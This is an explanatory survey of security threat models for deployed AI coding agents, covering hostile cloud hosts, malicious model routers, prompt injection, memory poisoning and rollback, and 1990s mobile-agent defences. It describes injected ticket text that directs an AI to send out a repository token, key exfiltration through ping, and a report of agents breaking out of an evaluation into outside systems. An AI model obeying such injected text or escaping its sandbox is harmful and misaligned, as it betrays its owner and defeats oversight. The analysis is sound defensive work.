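# Hostile hosts and hostile agents as threat models for deployed AI agents

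## The parts of a deployed agent and how to state a threat model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a task, requests an action such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result and requests the next action, until the task ends. Companies deploy agents to write software, handle customer requests and move data between services, often using machines and services that other firms operate. The machine or service that runs the agent may be hostile, in which case whoever controls it can read the agent's secrets or alter its inputs. The agent may also be hostile to the machine, to other agents or to its own owner, either because an outsider has taken it over or because its model pursues a goal nobody gave it.

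Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they control and know, what they want, and which attacks the analysis leaves out. Writing one for an agent requires listing the agent's parts and who controls each.

### One request from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, a company runs a coding agent on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The agent reaches its model through a router, a service that forwards requests to model providers and returns the replies. It also uses two tool servers, programs that provide actions an agent can take. One runs on the same machine and works on the company's code repository. The other belongs to an outside vendor and holds the company's bug tickets. The agent has a repository token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it push code. It delegates testing to another firm's agent. A developer types,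 "Fix the date bug in ticket 214."

The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. (The word also names the code that runs software tests or scores models on benchmarks.) De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of an agent harness: a loop, a tool interface, management of what enters the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A harness can be small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent called Ark, whose main loop takes 18 lines of a 1,471-line program. Ark solved 8 of the 10 tasks in Valente's own benchmark. Its system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, is longer than the loop. Production harnesses add much more. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*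 (2026) has approval prompts, detection of dangerous commands and a cap on the number of iterations.

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so before each call the harness rebuilds the context, the full text that the model will read: system prompt, task, and earlier tool calls with their results. If a tool printed a password ten steps ago and the harness has not trimmed that output, the harness sends the password again with every later call.

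The call then reaches the router. One encrypted connection runs from the agent to the router, and another runs from the router to the provider. At the router itself, the prompts, tool definitions, tool results and replies are in plain text, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The router checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider and attaches that account's credential. The agent cannot tell whether the reply it gets is the provider's or a substitute. Routers are common. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) counts 1.25 million downloads of a single open-source router template.

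The provider's machines compute a reply that contains a tool call to read ticket 214. The harness, not the model, parses the reply and carries out the call. Xie and colleagues point out that a call that a coding agent's harness executes has the same authority as the developer.

Both tool servers in the example use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find services and agree on data formats. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, makes explicit that an ordinary local MCP server runs as native code under the host account. The repository server can therefore open any file that the account can open, unless something else confines it. The ticket server runs on its vendor's machines and can affect the company only through the text it returns, which anyone with permission to file a ticket may have written.

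The harness adds the result to the context and the loop repeats. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides one harness's cycle into six phases: set up the prompt and tools, build the context, call the model, decide whether its output is an answer or a tool call, collect the result, and check whether the context has grown too long. After some rounds the agent has a fix and sends it to the testing firm's agent, which has its own host, harness and model, none of which the company can see. At the end the harness may save notes for next time. Ark discards its memory on exit, but the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* puts stored memory into the system prompt, so a note saved last month reappears among the agent's standing instructions.

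| Part | Who controls it | Secret or authority it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | Sets the task, approves risky actions |
| Rented machine | The cloud provider below the operating system, the company above it | Everything in memory and on disk |
| Harness | The company, and whoever wrote the code | Repository token, router key, full context |
| Router | The router's operator | Plain text of each call and reply, provider credentials |
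| Model | The model provider | The context during a call, the choice of the next action |
| Repository server | Its author, and the company that installed it | Use of the token, the account's access to files |
| Ticket server | The vendor, and in part anyone who files a ticket | Ticket data, a way into the context |
| Testing agent | The other firm | A copy of the code, the verdict on whether it works |
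| Stored memory | Anyone who can write to the disk, the agent included | Influence over later sessions |

### Prompt injection

Suppose a stranger adds a line to ticket 214 instructing any AI working on it to send the repository token to a certain address. If the model obeys, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "agent hijacking" for this kind of attack through ingested data. A hijacked agent was built in good faith by its makers but now serves an attacker.

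*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, traces the weakness to the way models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Databases once had a similar fault, which engineers dealt with through prepared statements that send the query and the user's data separately. No equivalent exists for language models. Developers can mark data with delimiters and train models to respect the marks, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around them. The record so far supports the paper's conjecture that they always will, but doesn't prove it.

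*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this fault as a failure to respect the rank of instruction sources. An agent should obey its developer before its operator, its operator before its user, and all of them before anything it finds in its environment. Tool output comes from the environment, which ranks lowest, yet most agents feed it back into planning as if it had authority.

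*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that succeeded without altering any part of the harness. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file telling Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to `ping`, a network utility that the harness let the agent run without human approval. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

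The harm from an attack can be delayed. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) collects 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources. Of the 34 that poison memory or a document store, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned entry, so a scan of the session in which the text arrived could miss the attack.

### What has to be trusted

Suppose the company wants to guarantee that the repository token never leaves the machine except to go to the repository. The parts that must work correctly for this guarantee to hold make up the trusted computing base. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. A part belongs to the TCB if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it.

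Two papers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper, leaves the model out and includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, which is the code that permits or rejects each action. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through agents' tools, includes the model's weights and system prompt, even though it also calls the model an untrusted code generator. Part of the disagreement is verbal. *SoK* lists components whose compromise would undermine security, and a poisoned model surely would in most systems running today. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a system should work, with guarantees that hold whichever model it uses. That design is the better target, but a company whose only protection for the token is a sentence in the system prompt has put the model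 in its trusted computing base, even if its security documents say otherwise.

The base also tends to be bigger than people expect. For *Agent libOS*, it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human who approves requests. Enabling the bundled graphical interface adds that interface's whole software supply chain.

The host operating system is on both the position paper's list and this one, and other recent designs make the same assumption. *AgentKernel* (2026) excludes a compromised host kernel, the core of the host's operating system, from its threat model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes the attacker has no direct access to the host. This is a fair simplification for studying hijacked agents, but none of these guarantees protects a company on a rented machine from the firm it rents from.

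### Position, knowledge, goal, persistence

Chu describes an attacker by four properties: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker's position may be external, able only to put content where the agent will find it; that of a semi-trusted principal, such as a malicious user with legitimate but limited access; or in the supply chain, with power over a model, tool or framework upstream. Knowledge ranges from black-box (inputs and outputs only) through gray-box (the architecture but not the model's weights) to white-box (everything). The goal may be to extract private data (confidentiality), alter the agent's behaviour (integrity) or stop it working (availability). Persistence is whether the attack is a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. A usable threat model must also say what it leaves out.

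In the hostile-host threat model, the attacker is the cloud provider, a dishonest employee of the provider, or an intruder who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

- Position: underneath the agent, with control of the machine's memory, disk, clock and network connection. None of Chu's three positions fits. His table of actors does include an operator, but that operator chooses the agent's tools and logging policy and has nothing to do with the hardware.
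- Knowledge: everything on the machine, including the harness code, the context and the token. The model's weights stay with the model provider, so this attacker is gray-box with respect to the model.
- Goal: copy the token and the source code, or alter a test result so that the agent commits a faulty fix. The attacker can also switch the machine off, which no software on it can prevent.
- Persistence: as long as the rental lasts, through any number of restarts of the agent.
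- Left out: a dishonest model provider, and attacks on the developer's laptop or on the servers that store the repository.

The threat model for a malicious router is similar, but the attacker has less access. The router can read and rewrite the agent's traffic with the model, but it can't access the disk unless it inserts a command into a tool call. Xie and colleagues likewise assume that the provider and the model are honest.

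The hostile agent takes more care, since it isn't obvious who the attacker is. A stranger wrote the line in ticket 214, but the program that acts on it is the company's own, under a legitimate account. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by taking the hijacking as given and starting the analysis at the moment when the agent already does the attacker's bidding with its own permissions. On that approach:

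- Position: inside the machine, with the agent's account, the repository token and a line to the testing agent. The stranger remains external.
- Knowledge: the harness's source code and default settings, down to log paths and tool names. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* grants the attacker this much, which is sensible when the harness is open source. The stranger does not know the model's weights.
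- Goal: send the token out, push a backdoor into the product, or mislead the testing agent.
- Persistence: one session if the injected line stays in the context, and indefinite once the agent saves it to stored memory.
- Left out: an attacker who also controls the host, or the code that checks the agent's actions.

An agent can be hostile even when no outsider is directing it. The model may carry a backdoor from poisoned training data, or it may pursue a goal in a way that its owner would forbid, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The form still works for these cases, with the agent itself as the attacker, but whoever fills in the goal line can only guess.

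The two statements can also describe stages of one attack. A hostile host can hijack an agent without changing the harness by editing the text of ticket 214 on its way to the model. If a hijacked agent then breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the operating system, every other agent on that machine is running on a hostile host.

### The 1999 division

Researchers worried about hostile hosts and hostile agents long before language models. In the 1990s they built mobile agents, programs that could pause on one computer, move to another with their data and resume there. According to *Languages for Mobile Agents* (2015), Karjoth, Lange and Oshima had separated three problems by 1997: protecting the host from the agent, the agent from other agents, and the agent from the host. *Mobile Agent Security*, a NIST report by Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), sorted the threats into four groups by attacker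 and target.

- Agent against platform. A visiting agent uses up the machine's computing resources, reads data it has no right to, or poses as another agent.
- Platform against agent. The machine can watch every instruction the agent executes, withhold service, or alter its code, data and messages. One of the report's examples is a platform that changes a "sell" message to "buy".
- Agent against agent, on the same platform. One agent impersonates another, floods it with messages, tampers with its data, or later denies that a transaction took place.
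- Outsiders against the platform. This group takes in remote users and conventional network attacks, and also agents and platforms located elsewhere.

NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's report on 1 August 2018, on the ground that current environments and technologies had become far more complex than those it treated. The directions of attack have held up well all the same. The cloud provider in the running example can do everything in the second group, and the report already conceded that an agent cannot prevent a malicious platform from tampering with it, only take measures to detect the tampering. (Why a program has so little power over the machine that runs it is a question of its own.)

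The grouping fits some cases less well. Mobile agents met on a shared machine, but the testing agent runs on another firm's machine, so an attack by it counts as an outsider attack under the 1999 scheme. The ticket vendor, the stranger and the router would have to go in the same group. The router, at least, fits better in the execution environment alongside the host, because it can read and rewrite the agent's traffic much as a platform can.

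Jansen and Karygiannis supposed that an attacker would modify a trusted agent's code to make it malicious, and they called this a particularly insidious attack. Their remedy was for the author to sign the code, so that any later change could be detected. But the behavior of an agent built on a language model also depends on everything it reads, which no author can sign in advance. A signature on the coding agent's harness is still worth having, but it would remain valid even if the agent mailed out the token by following an instruction in a ticket.

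A mobile agent exposed itself to each machine it visited. The coding agent stays on one machine, but its data travels more because it sends its context through the router to the provider at every step.

### Catalogues of agent threats

Several organizations now publish lists of threats to agents. OWASP, a software security foundation, released a guide to agentic threats in February 2025 and later a top-ten list for agentic applications. *MATRA* (2026) describes the guide as covering agent design, memory, planning, tool use and deployment. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds ATLAS strongest on prompt injection, the model supply chain and the abuse of trust between agents. MAESTRO, another framework, also covers infrastructure and governance, according to *A Survey of Agentic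 AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Such lists are useful for checking what a defence covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter that inspects single exchanges with an agent, addresses 8 of the 17 threats in OWASP's guide and 6 of those in its top ten. Most of the threats it misses involve groups of agents, sandboxing or the supply chain, which no filter on single exchanges could catch.

Academic taxonomies classify attacks on agents in different ways. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) sorts over thirty techniques by what the attacker exploits: the input, the model, the surrounding system and its private data, or the protocols between agents and tools. Chu classifies attacks by layer, using seven layers from the base model up to governance, and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect. Only 9 of his 144 classifications of published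 work are of slow attacks in the top three layers, though he coded the papers alone, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. His proof that a defence in one layer cannot detect an attack in another follows almost directly from his assumptions that layers share no data and that each defence monitors only one layer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) labels each threat by the part affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the kind of agent tested. It also separates threats that someone has written about from attacks that someone has carried out.

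The collection by Truong-Le and colleagues gives the best sense of where research effort has gone. They assign each attack to one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism:

| Class | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 |
| Memory and document-store poisoning | 34 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 |
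| Backdoors with triggers | 19 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 |
| Manipulation of goals and plans | 11 |

These numbers describe the literature, not how often anyone attacks a real system. They are also imprecise. Before reconciling their work, the two coders shared only 164 of 367 attack identifiers, and on the shared records that both had classified, they chose the same class 79 per cent of the time. It is still clear that nearly everything in the table reaches the agent through something it reads, installs or talks to. A malicious router might fit under supply chain, but no class covers the operator of the machine.

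## Why a program cannot check the machine that runs it

The sender of a mobile agent often relied on a stranger to run it, and that stranger might gain by cheating. Researchers in the 1990s called this the malicious host problem, which ordinary software rarely had. The coding agent in the running example stays on one rented machine, but it is in the same position because another firm controls the processor that executes it.

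Bennet Yee, a computer scientist who worked on a mobile-agent system called Sanctuary, explained why an agent cannot protect itself by checking the machine before doing anything sensitive.

### Yee's argument

Suppose the company writes such a check into its harness. Before loading the repository token, the harness requires proof that the machine belongs to an approved operator.

1. The harness carries a root certificate, a public key that the company trusts, in a part of its code that never changes.
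2. It sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a signature on that number, with a chain of certificates leading back to the root.
3. The harness verifies the chain and stores the result as true or false.
4. A conditional branch reads the result. If it is true, the harness loads the token. If it is false, the harness stops.

All four steps are instructions executed by the machine being checked. A malicious host can skip the check by moving the program counter, the processor's record of which instruction comes next, past it. It can also let the check run and fail, then take the "true" branch anyway. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the host doesn't need to forge a signature or otherwise attack the cryptography. A second check that tests whether the first one ran has the same weakness.

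The problem extends to everything else the program does. A dishonest server may make one conditional branch work differently or make up the entire result (Yee, 2002, *CSE 227* lecture notes). *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) gives the example of a shopping agent that visits florists in turn. The agent's code checks whether the current shop's price beats the best so far and whether this shop is the last on the list. A host that makes both tests come out true gets the order, whatever it charges. The host hasn't changed the agent's code, so the author's signature on that code remains valid.

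An agent cannot protect its secrets from the host any better than it can protect its decisions. *Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002) accepts that agents cannot securely hide keys from the servers they run on, and that correct execution depends on the server and all the software beneath it. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán) adds that the host can experiment on the agent by feeding it data, watching its reaction, resetting it to its initial state and trying again. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider can do this with a snapshot and a restore, which are routine operations.

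The argument applies only to checks that run on the suspect machine and guard something already on it. If the repository's own server required proof before issuing a token, the host could skip any branch in the program and still have no token to load. The proof would have to come from something the host can't imitate, which trusted execution environments are designed to provide.

Environmental key generation is a software-only proposal intended to avoid the need for a branch. The agent carries some of its code in encrypted form and derives the key from data it searches for at the host, such as a particular phrase in a database. Without the phrase, the host cannot unlock the code by forcing a branch. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that a host in full control can still wait for the phrase to appear and then make the agent print the decrypted code instead of executing it.

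### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin disputed many researchers' conclusion that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep a mobile program's secrets from its host. They observed, in effect, that a host must execute the agent's instructions but need not be able to understand what it is computing. The owner can encrypt a function, the host can run the encrypted version on its own input, and the result is encrypted too.

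Suppose the owner wants to evaluate a private formula, f(x) = 3x² + 2x + 5, on a number held by the host. The owner needs an additively homomorphic encryption scheme, in which anyone holding the encryptions E(a) and E(b) can compute E(a + b) without decrypting either. Adding E(a) to itself gives E(2a), so by repeating the addition the host can also multiply an encrypted number by any unencrypted number it has.

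1. The owner encrypts the coefficients and sends E(3), E(2) and E(5) to the host. The decryption key stays at home.
2. The host's number is x = 4, so x² = 16. From E(3) it computes E(3 × 16) = E(48), and from E(2) it computes E(2 × 4) = E(8).
3. The host adds the three encrypted terms to get E(48 + 8 + 5) = E(61) and sends it back.
4. The owner decrypts 61, which is f(4).

The encryption has to be randomized, so that two encryptions of 3 look different. Otherwise the host could encrypt small numbers itself and compare them with the encrypted coefficients. The host can see that the function has three coefficients, but it learns neither their values nor the answer. The owner could also hide the number of coefficients by adding encrypted zeros. Software alone can therefore hide a computation from its host, at least for polynomials, which was once believed impossible.

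The scheme hides the function and its result, but it doesn't ensure that the host did what it was asked. The host can refuse to run anything and send no message back. It can replay yesterday's E(61) instead of computing today's answer. It can also lie about its input. If it uses x = 10, it returns E(325), which decrypts to a valid value of f. In the basic scheme, it can even add 10 to the answer, turning E(61) into E(71), without learning either number.

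The most serious restriction for an agent is that it can't use the answer, 61, while it is on the host, because only the owner can read it. If the agent needs the value to make a decision there, it must carry the decryption key, which the host can then take.

Letting the host see the outputs but not the key does not solve the problem. *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, a 2003 survey by Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, reports the objection that such a host can run the code again on inputs of its choice. Three runs are enough to recover the formula above. The host finds f(0) = 5, f(1) = 10 and f(−1) = 6. The constant is therefore 5, and the other two coefficients add up to 10 − 5 = 5 and differ by 6 − 5 = 1, so they are 3 and 2. Even a host with no interest in the formula can try many inputs and send back whichever output suits it.

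Sander and Tschudin proposed undetachable signatures, which let an agent sign a purchase at the host without carrying its owner's private key. The survey by Claessens and colleagues describes a later version built on RSA, a standard signature method. The owner hashes her identity and her requirements (say, flowers for under 30 euros) into a number h. She signs it with her private key d, giving k = hᵈ mod n. The agent carries h and k but never d. A florist hashes its bid into a number x and computes hˣ and kˣ. Since (hᵈ)ˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ, kˣ is a valid signature on hˣ, and it ties the florist's bid to the owner's requirements. The florist cannot use k to sign something unrelated, but it can still bid 29.99 euros every time. A company gets similar protection when it gives its coding agent a token that works for only one branch of one repository, since a thief could use the token only on that branch.

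### Traces, scrambling, copies and hardware

Other researchers accepted that the host would see everything and tried to catch it cheating. In Giovanni Vigna's scheme, which Hohl describes in detail, each host keeps a trace of the statements the agent executed and every value that came from outside. The host signs hashes of the trace and the agent's final state, and passes them to the next host. If the owner later suspects fraud, she requests the trace, checks it against the signed hash and reruns the agent with the recorded inputs. If the rerun ends in a different state from the one the host signed, the host cheated.

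The method can't detect a host that only reads the agent's state, because reading doesn't change it. It also can't detect a host that records false inputs, because the owner's rerun will use those same inputs. In Hohl's variant, the next host checks each run immediately, which roughly doubles the computation and fails if two consecutive hosts collude.

A language-model agent's harness would suit this method fairly well, because it is ordinary code that the owner can replay. But the model's replies reach the harness from outside, so they count as inputs, and the host could record a reply that the model never gave. Asking the model again would settle little, because models usually pick their words partly at random and an honest second run may differ. The owner would need the provider to sign each reply together with the exact request that produced it. The owner could then use a trace to prove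 that the host had altered the model's decisions, but still couldn't confirm the host's claims about the contents of a file on its own disk.

Hohl also proposed scrambling the agent's code so thoroughly that nobody could understand it before an expiry date, after which the agent's secrets would be worthless. He conceded that nobody knew whether any scrambling was strong enough, or how to calculate the date. Scrambling suits the coding agent poorly because much of what it has to protect is the plain text in its context, which the harness has to produce in a form the model can read. The expiry date is more useful. A token that expires after ten minutes limits what a thief can do with it a week later, but doesn't stop a host from copying the token and using it immediately.

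Replication sends copies of the agent to several independent hosts and takes the majority result. It works while honest hosts are in the majority and all of them have the same data. Language-model agents would have to vote on something firmer than their prose, such as whether the tests pass, because honest copies will word their answers differently. Each copy also needs the source code and perhaps the token, so replication protects the result at the price of more machines from which to steal the secrets. (Voting among agents that may themselves be hostile raises further problems.)

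Wilhelm and colleagues argued that only trusted, tamper-proof hardware could force a host to keep to a policy. They proposed placing a sealed computer at the host's premises that generates its own private key and never reveals it, even to the machine's owner. The agent's owner must then trust the manufacturer. In 1999 Hohl could find nobody making such devices, because no commercial application needed them, but cloud providers now rent out later versions.

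Without any of these, the company relies on what Wilhelm and colleagues classify as trust based on reputation or on control and punishment. The cloud provider has a reputation to protect and is bound by a contract. That is probably good enough for most work, but it depends on somebody discovering a violation, and a dishonest employee may be able to read an agent's memory without leaving a trace.

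### What encrypted model inference costs in 2026

When Hohl assessed encrypted functions in 1999, the technique worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, and no one had implemented it. Fully homomorphic encryption has since removed the limit on which functions can be used, because it allows encrypted numbers to be added and multiplied as many times as the computation needs. Several groups have now run language models this way.

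Encrypted inference reverses Sander and Tschudin's arrangement. The model, which is the function here, sits unencrypted on the server, and the client encrypts the input. A server that knows the weights 3 and 2 can turn the encrypted values E(a) and E(b) into E(3a + 2b), and much of a language model consists of sums like that. The server has to approximate the remaining steps with polynomials, including the softmax that sets how much attention each word receives. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. When that capacity runs out, the server must restore it with an operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured one bootstrap at 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, and a single generated word needs over a thousand of them.

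The AR-HE system runs the whole generation loop on the server. It selects each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the client can send a prompt and go offline until the answer is ready. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier task, the prefill, in which a model processes the prompt before generating anything.

| Work done under encryption | Hardware | Time | Measured by |
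|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prefill of 128 private tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | You and colleagues |
| The same | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | You and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small, processing the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 seconds | Kanpak and Unat |
| GPT-2 small, each generated token | One H100 | 544 seconds | Kanpak and Unat |

Prefill looks almost practical, at under a second per token on one processor, but generation does not, even though GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with less than a fiftieth of Llama-3-8B's parameters. Prefill is probably faster partly because a server can pack many prompt tokens into the same ciphertexts and process them together, whereas it must generate tokens one after another. *MOAI (2026)*, another encrypted inference system, lists amortized times for operations in Llama-3-8B with a single input token. The listed times add up to about 24 seconds of processor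 time per layer, or about 13 minutes over the model's 32 layers.

Kanpak and Unat project that Llama-3-8B would need 0.44 hours of bootstrapping for each generated token, with only 32 tokens of context. At that rate, a 50-token tool call would take 22 hours. A coding agent makes many such calls, with contexts of thousands of tokens, and usually runs on a much larger model.

Encrypted computation is rapidly getting faster. The optimizations in AR-HE cut the time for a GPT-2 token from 4,715 seconds to 544, and You et al. ran an older model, BERT-Base, 24.5 times faster than the latency reported for an earlier system. Current speeds are therefore a weak basis for rejecting encrypted agents.

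A more lasting concern is that these systems are designed for a semi-honest server, one that follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data. Kanpak and Unat make this assumption. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference (2026)* makes it too and treats prompt length and running time as public. Yee's host does not follow the protocol. Encryption would still hide the prompt from such a host, but the client would have no assurance that the answer came from the right model, or from any model at all.

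### An agent has to act in the open

If encrypted inference added no overhead, it would be an excellent way to have a server score a confidential medical record. The client sends encrypted data, the server computes on it, and the client decrypts the score locally, so no one needs to be able to read anything in between.

An agent's harness must read each model reply in plaintext to find any tool calls, and the tools need actual file names or commands. Each reply therefore has to be decrypted, and how much the encryption protects depends on where that happens. If the decryption key is with the harness on the rented machine, the cloud provider can copy it from memory. Encryption then hides the context from the router and the model provider, which may be well worth having, but not from the host. If the key is on the company's own machine, at least the part of the harness that reads replies and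 issues commands has to move there too.

Agents also lose most of AR-HE's main advantage, which is that the client can go offline. An agent's next input depends on what the last tool returned, so the client has to reconnect after every call. The client must also fix the number of tokens in advance, because the server cannot detect where a tool call ends.

The host can also learn from the agent's actions. By watching the agent open the date-handling code, run the tests and push a change, it can work out much of what ticket 214 says. Jansen and Karygiannis made the same point about a mobile agent that contacts a travel agent: the host learns that the owner will be away from home, even if it never reads a message. The host can also supply the files that the agent reads, observe its actions, restore a snapshot and try different files. This is the same method as the three-run attack on the polynomial,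 except that a language model is far too complicated to recover from a few outputs. But the host usually needs only an input that leads to the action it wants, and a language model's input can contain instructions.

A less ambitious remedy, also from the 1990s literature, is to keep the agent that makes decisions on its owner's machine. In one design that Claessens and colleagues describe, a master agent stays there and sends out slave agents that can negotiate but cannot complete a purchase. The slave agents return with offers signed by the hosts. A company could do the same with the coding agent by keeping the harness and the repository token on a machine it controls and using the rented machine only for jobs such as running tests. The cloud provider would still see the code under test and could still lie about the results, but it would not have access to the token.

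## What a hostile host or model router can do to an agent

Someone who controls the rented machine's hypervisor can read and change everything the coding agent keeps there, and decide when the agent runs. They can also edit the machine's logs, so the company has to get evidence of an attack from elsewhere, such as the repository server, the model provider or a second machine.

### The host's powers, and what the owner could notice

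A host can read and copy an agent's memory almost without trace, because the agent behaves as before. The company learns of the theft only if the thief uses something he took. The repository's access log might then show the token being used from an unfamiliar address, but if the thief pushes code from the rented machine, the entry will look ordinary. The company can also plant a canary, a credential with no legitimate use, which reveals the theft if the thief tries every key he finds. A thief who only wanted the source code won't trigger it.

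The host can also change what the agent reads. It can turn a failed test into a passed one before the output reaches the harness, or add a sentence to the system prompt as the request leaves the machine. The false test result is easier to discover, because the company can run the same tests on the same commit on its own machine. A different result points either to tampering by the host or to an innocent difference between the two machines. The added sentence is harder to find, because the harness's copy of the system prompt may still be intact. Only the model provider received the altered version, so the company would need the provider to keep the company's requests and share them.

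Third, the host can replace the model. The harness normally verifies a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server, but that check runs on the host, which can skip it for the reason Yee gave. The host can then send the requests to a cheaper model, or to one trained to write insecure code. The provider's usage statement would show fewer tokens than the agent appeared to use, so a careful host would also send the requests to the proper model and discard the replies, and the company would pay for them. The company could test the model with questions that the proper model reliably gets right, but a weaker model may also pass an easy test, and a host that recognizes the questions can send them to the proper model.

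Restoring an old state is a subtler attack, because everything the agent reads is genuine. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on DeepSeek Harness, a coding-agent harness, with the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model. A project's memory file specified where the agent should send code patches for security review. The first version approved an outside vendor. A later version withdrew that approval for confidential work and required embargoed patches to go to an internal service. The two services' tools had identical descriptions. The attacker stopped the agent, restored the first version of the file and let the agent resume. When the user asked it to submit an embargoed patch to the currently authorized service, the agent sent the patch to the vendor in all 10 trials.

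Five existing defences did little better. With four of them the patch leaked in every trial, and with the fifth, which validates memories by consensus, it leaked in 7 of 10. One of the four signs every memory entry, but this doesn't stop a rollback because the old file's signatures are still valid, and any counter or hash stored beside the file is rolled back with it. Ten trials is a small number, though the mechanism leaves little room for chance. To catch the rollback, the company needs to keep a record of the latest version where the host can't rewind it, and check the file against that record before each run. Jin and colleagues keep the record on separate trusted hardware and also run the check inside trusted hardware, since a hostile host could otherwise skip it. The attack then failed in all 10 trials.

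Finally, the host controls when the agent runs. It can pause a purchasing agent for an hour after it reads a price and before it places an order. Because the host also controls the agent's clock, the agent can't detect the gap. The owner can notice the delay on her own clock, but she may not be able to tell whether the host caused it deliberately, since slow model calls and busy servers also cause delays.

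A host can do more damage by making the agent repeat an action. The host takes a snapshot just before the agent orders something, lets the order go through and then restores the snapshot. The agent now has no record of the order, so it orders again. The seller can see both orders and may be able to catch the repeat, since many services let a client attach an identifier to each request and ignore a second request with the same identifier. This works if the agent derives the identifier from the task, for example from a ticket number. If the agent picks a random identifier after each restart, the seller will treat the second order as new.

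### Malware on the developer's own machine

Suppose the harness runs on the developer's laptop, and she installs a program that turns out to be malicious. The malware can usually read and write whatever her account can, including the agent's settings, its memory files and often its credentials. Day to day, it may do as much harm as a hostile cloud operator. But the malware runs on top of the operating system, while the cloud operator works beneath it. As long as the malware hasn't taken over the operating system, the company still controls a layer that the malware can't change. The company can run security software there, store the settings under a separate account so that ordinary programs can't change them, and compare them with a clean copy.

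The settings deserve this protection because they commonly determine which commands run without approval, which tools the harness loads and where it sends its model requests. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, points out that changing a single address puts a router between an agent and its model. Crosley is warning developers who make this change themselves without much thought, but malware could make the same edit. Crosley also cites a warning in the Claude Code documentation that a mistyped path in the settings file silently disables the check that should run before each tool call. An attacker could therefore remove a safeguard with an edit that looks like a typo.

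Memory files are harder to guard than settings. Settings rarely change, so any unexpected change is suspicious, but an agent may rewrite its memory in every session. *MemMorph* (2026), a paper on steering agents' choice of tools through their memory, includes an attacker who writes directly to the memory store. Agents often pass a new memory through a model that summarizes or rewrites it before storage. The prompt for that step is typically public, so the attacker can run it to see what form a stored entry would take.

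*From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports that a single malicious memory among 100 harmless ones could still change an agent's behaviour, with success rates of 91.7, 94.4 and 100 per cent in the three results it lists. Those tests used a retrieval setting that ranks some memories above others, so the rates may be lower under other settings. Correcting the agent through its prompt didn't work as long as it could still retrieve the malicious entry. If a developer removes the malware but keeps the memory file, the agent may therefore keep following the attacker's instructions.

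The off-machine record that Jin and colleagues propose would help here too, because it lists every authorized change to the memory. But their design trusts the user, who approves any edit made outside the agent's normal work. They don't claim to stop malware that can give approvals in the user's name.

### An honest answer, altered on the way back

A model router can read every request and reply in plain text. It doesn't have to break any encryption, because the customer has set the router's address as the destination for requests. It can't search the disk or rewind the agent.

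Routers also buy from one another. In an example that Crosley relays, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller uses keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the request through a service called OpenRouter, which passes it to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four parties can read and change everything.

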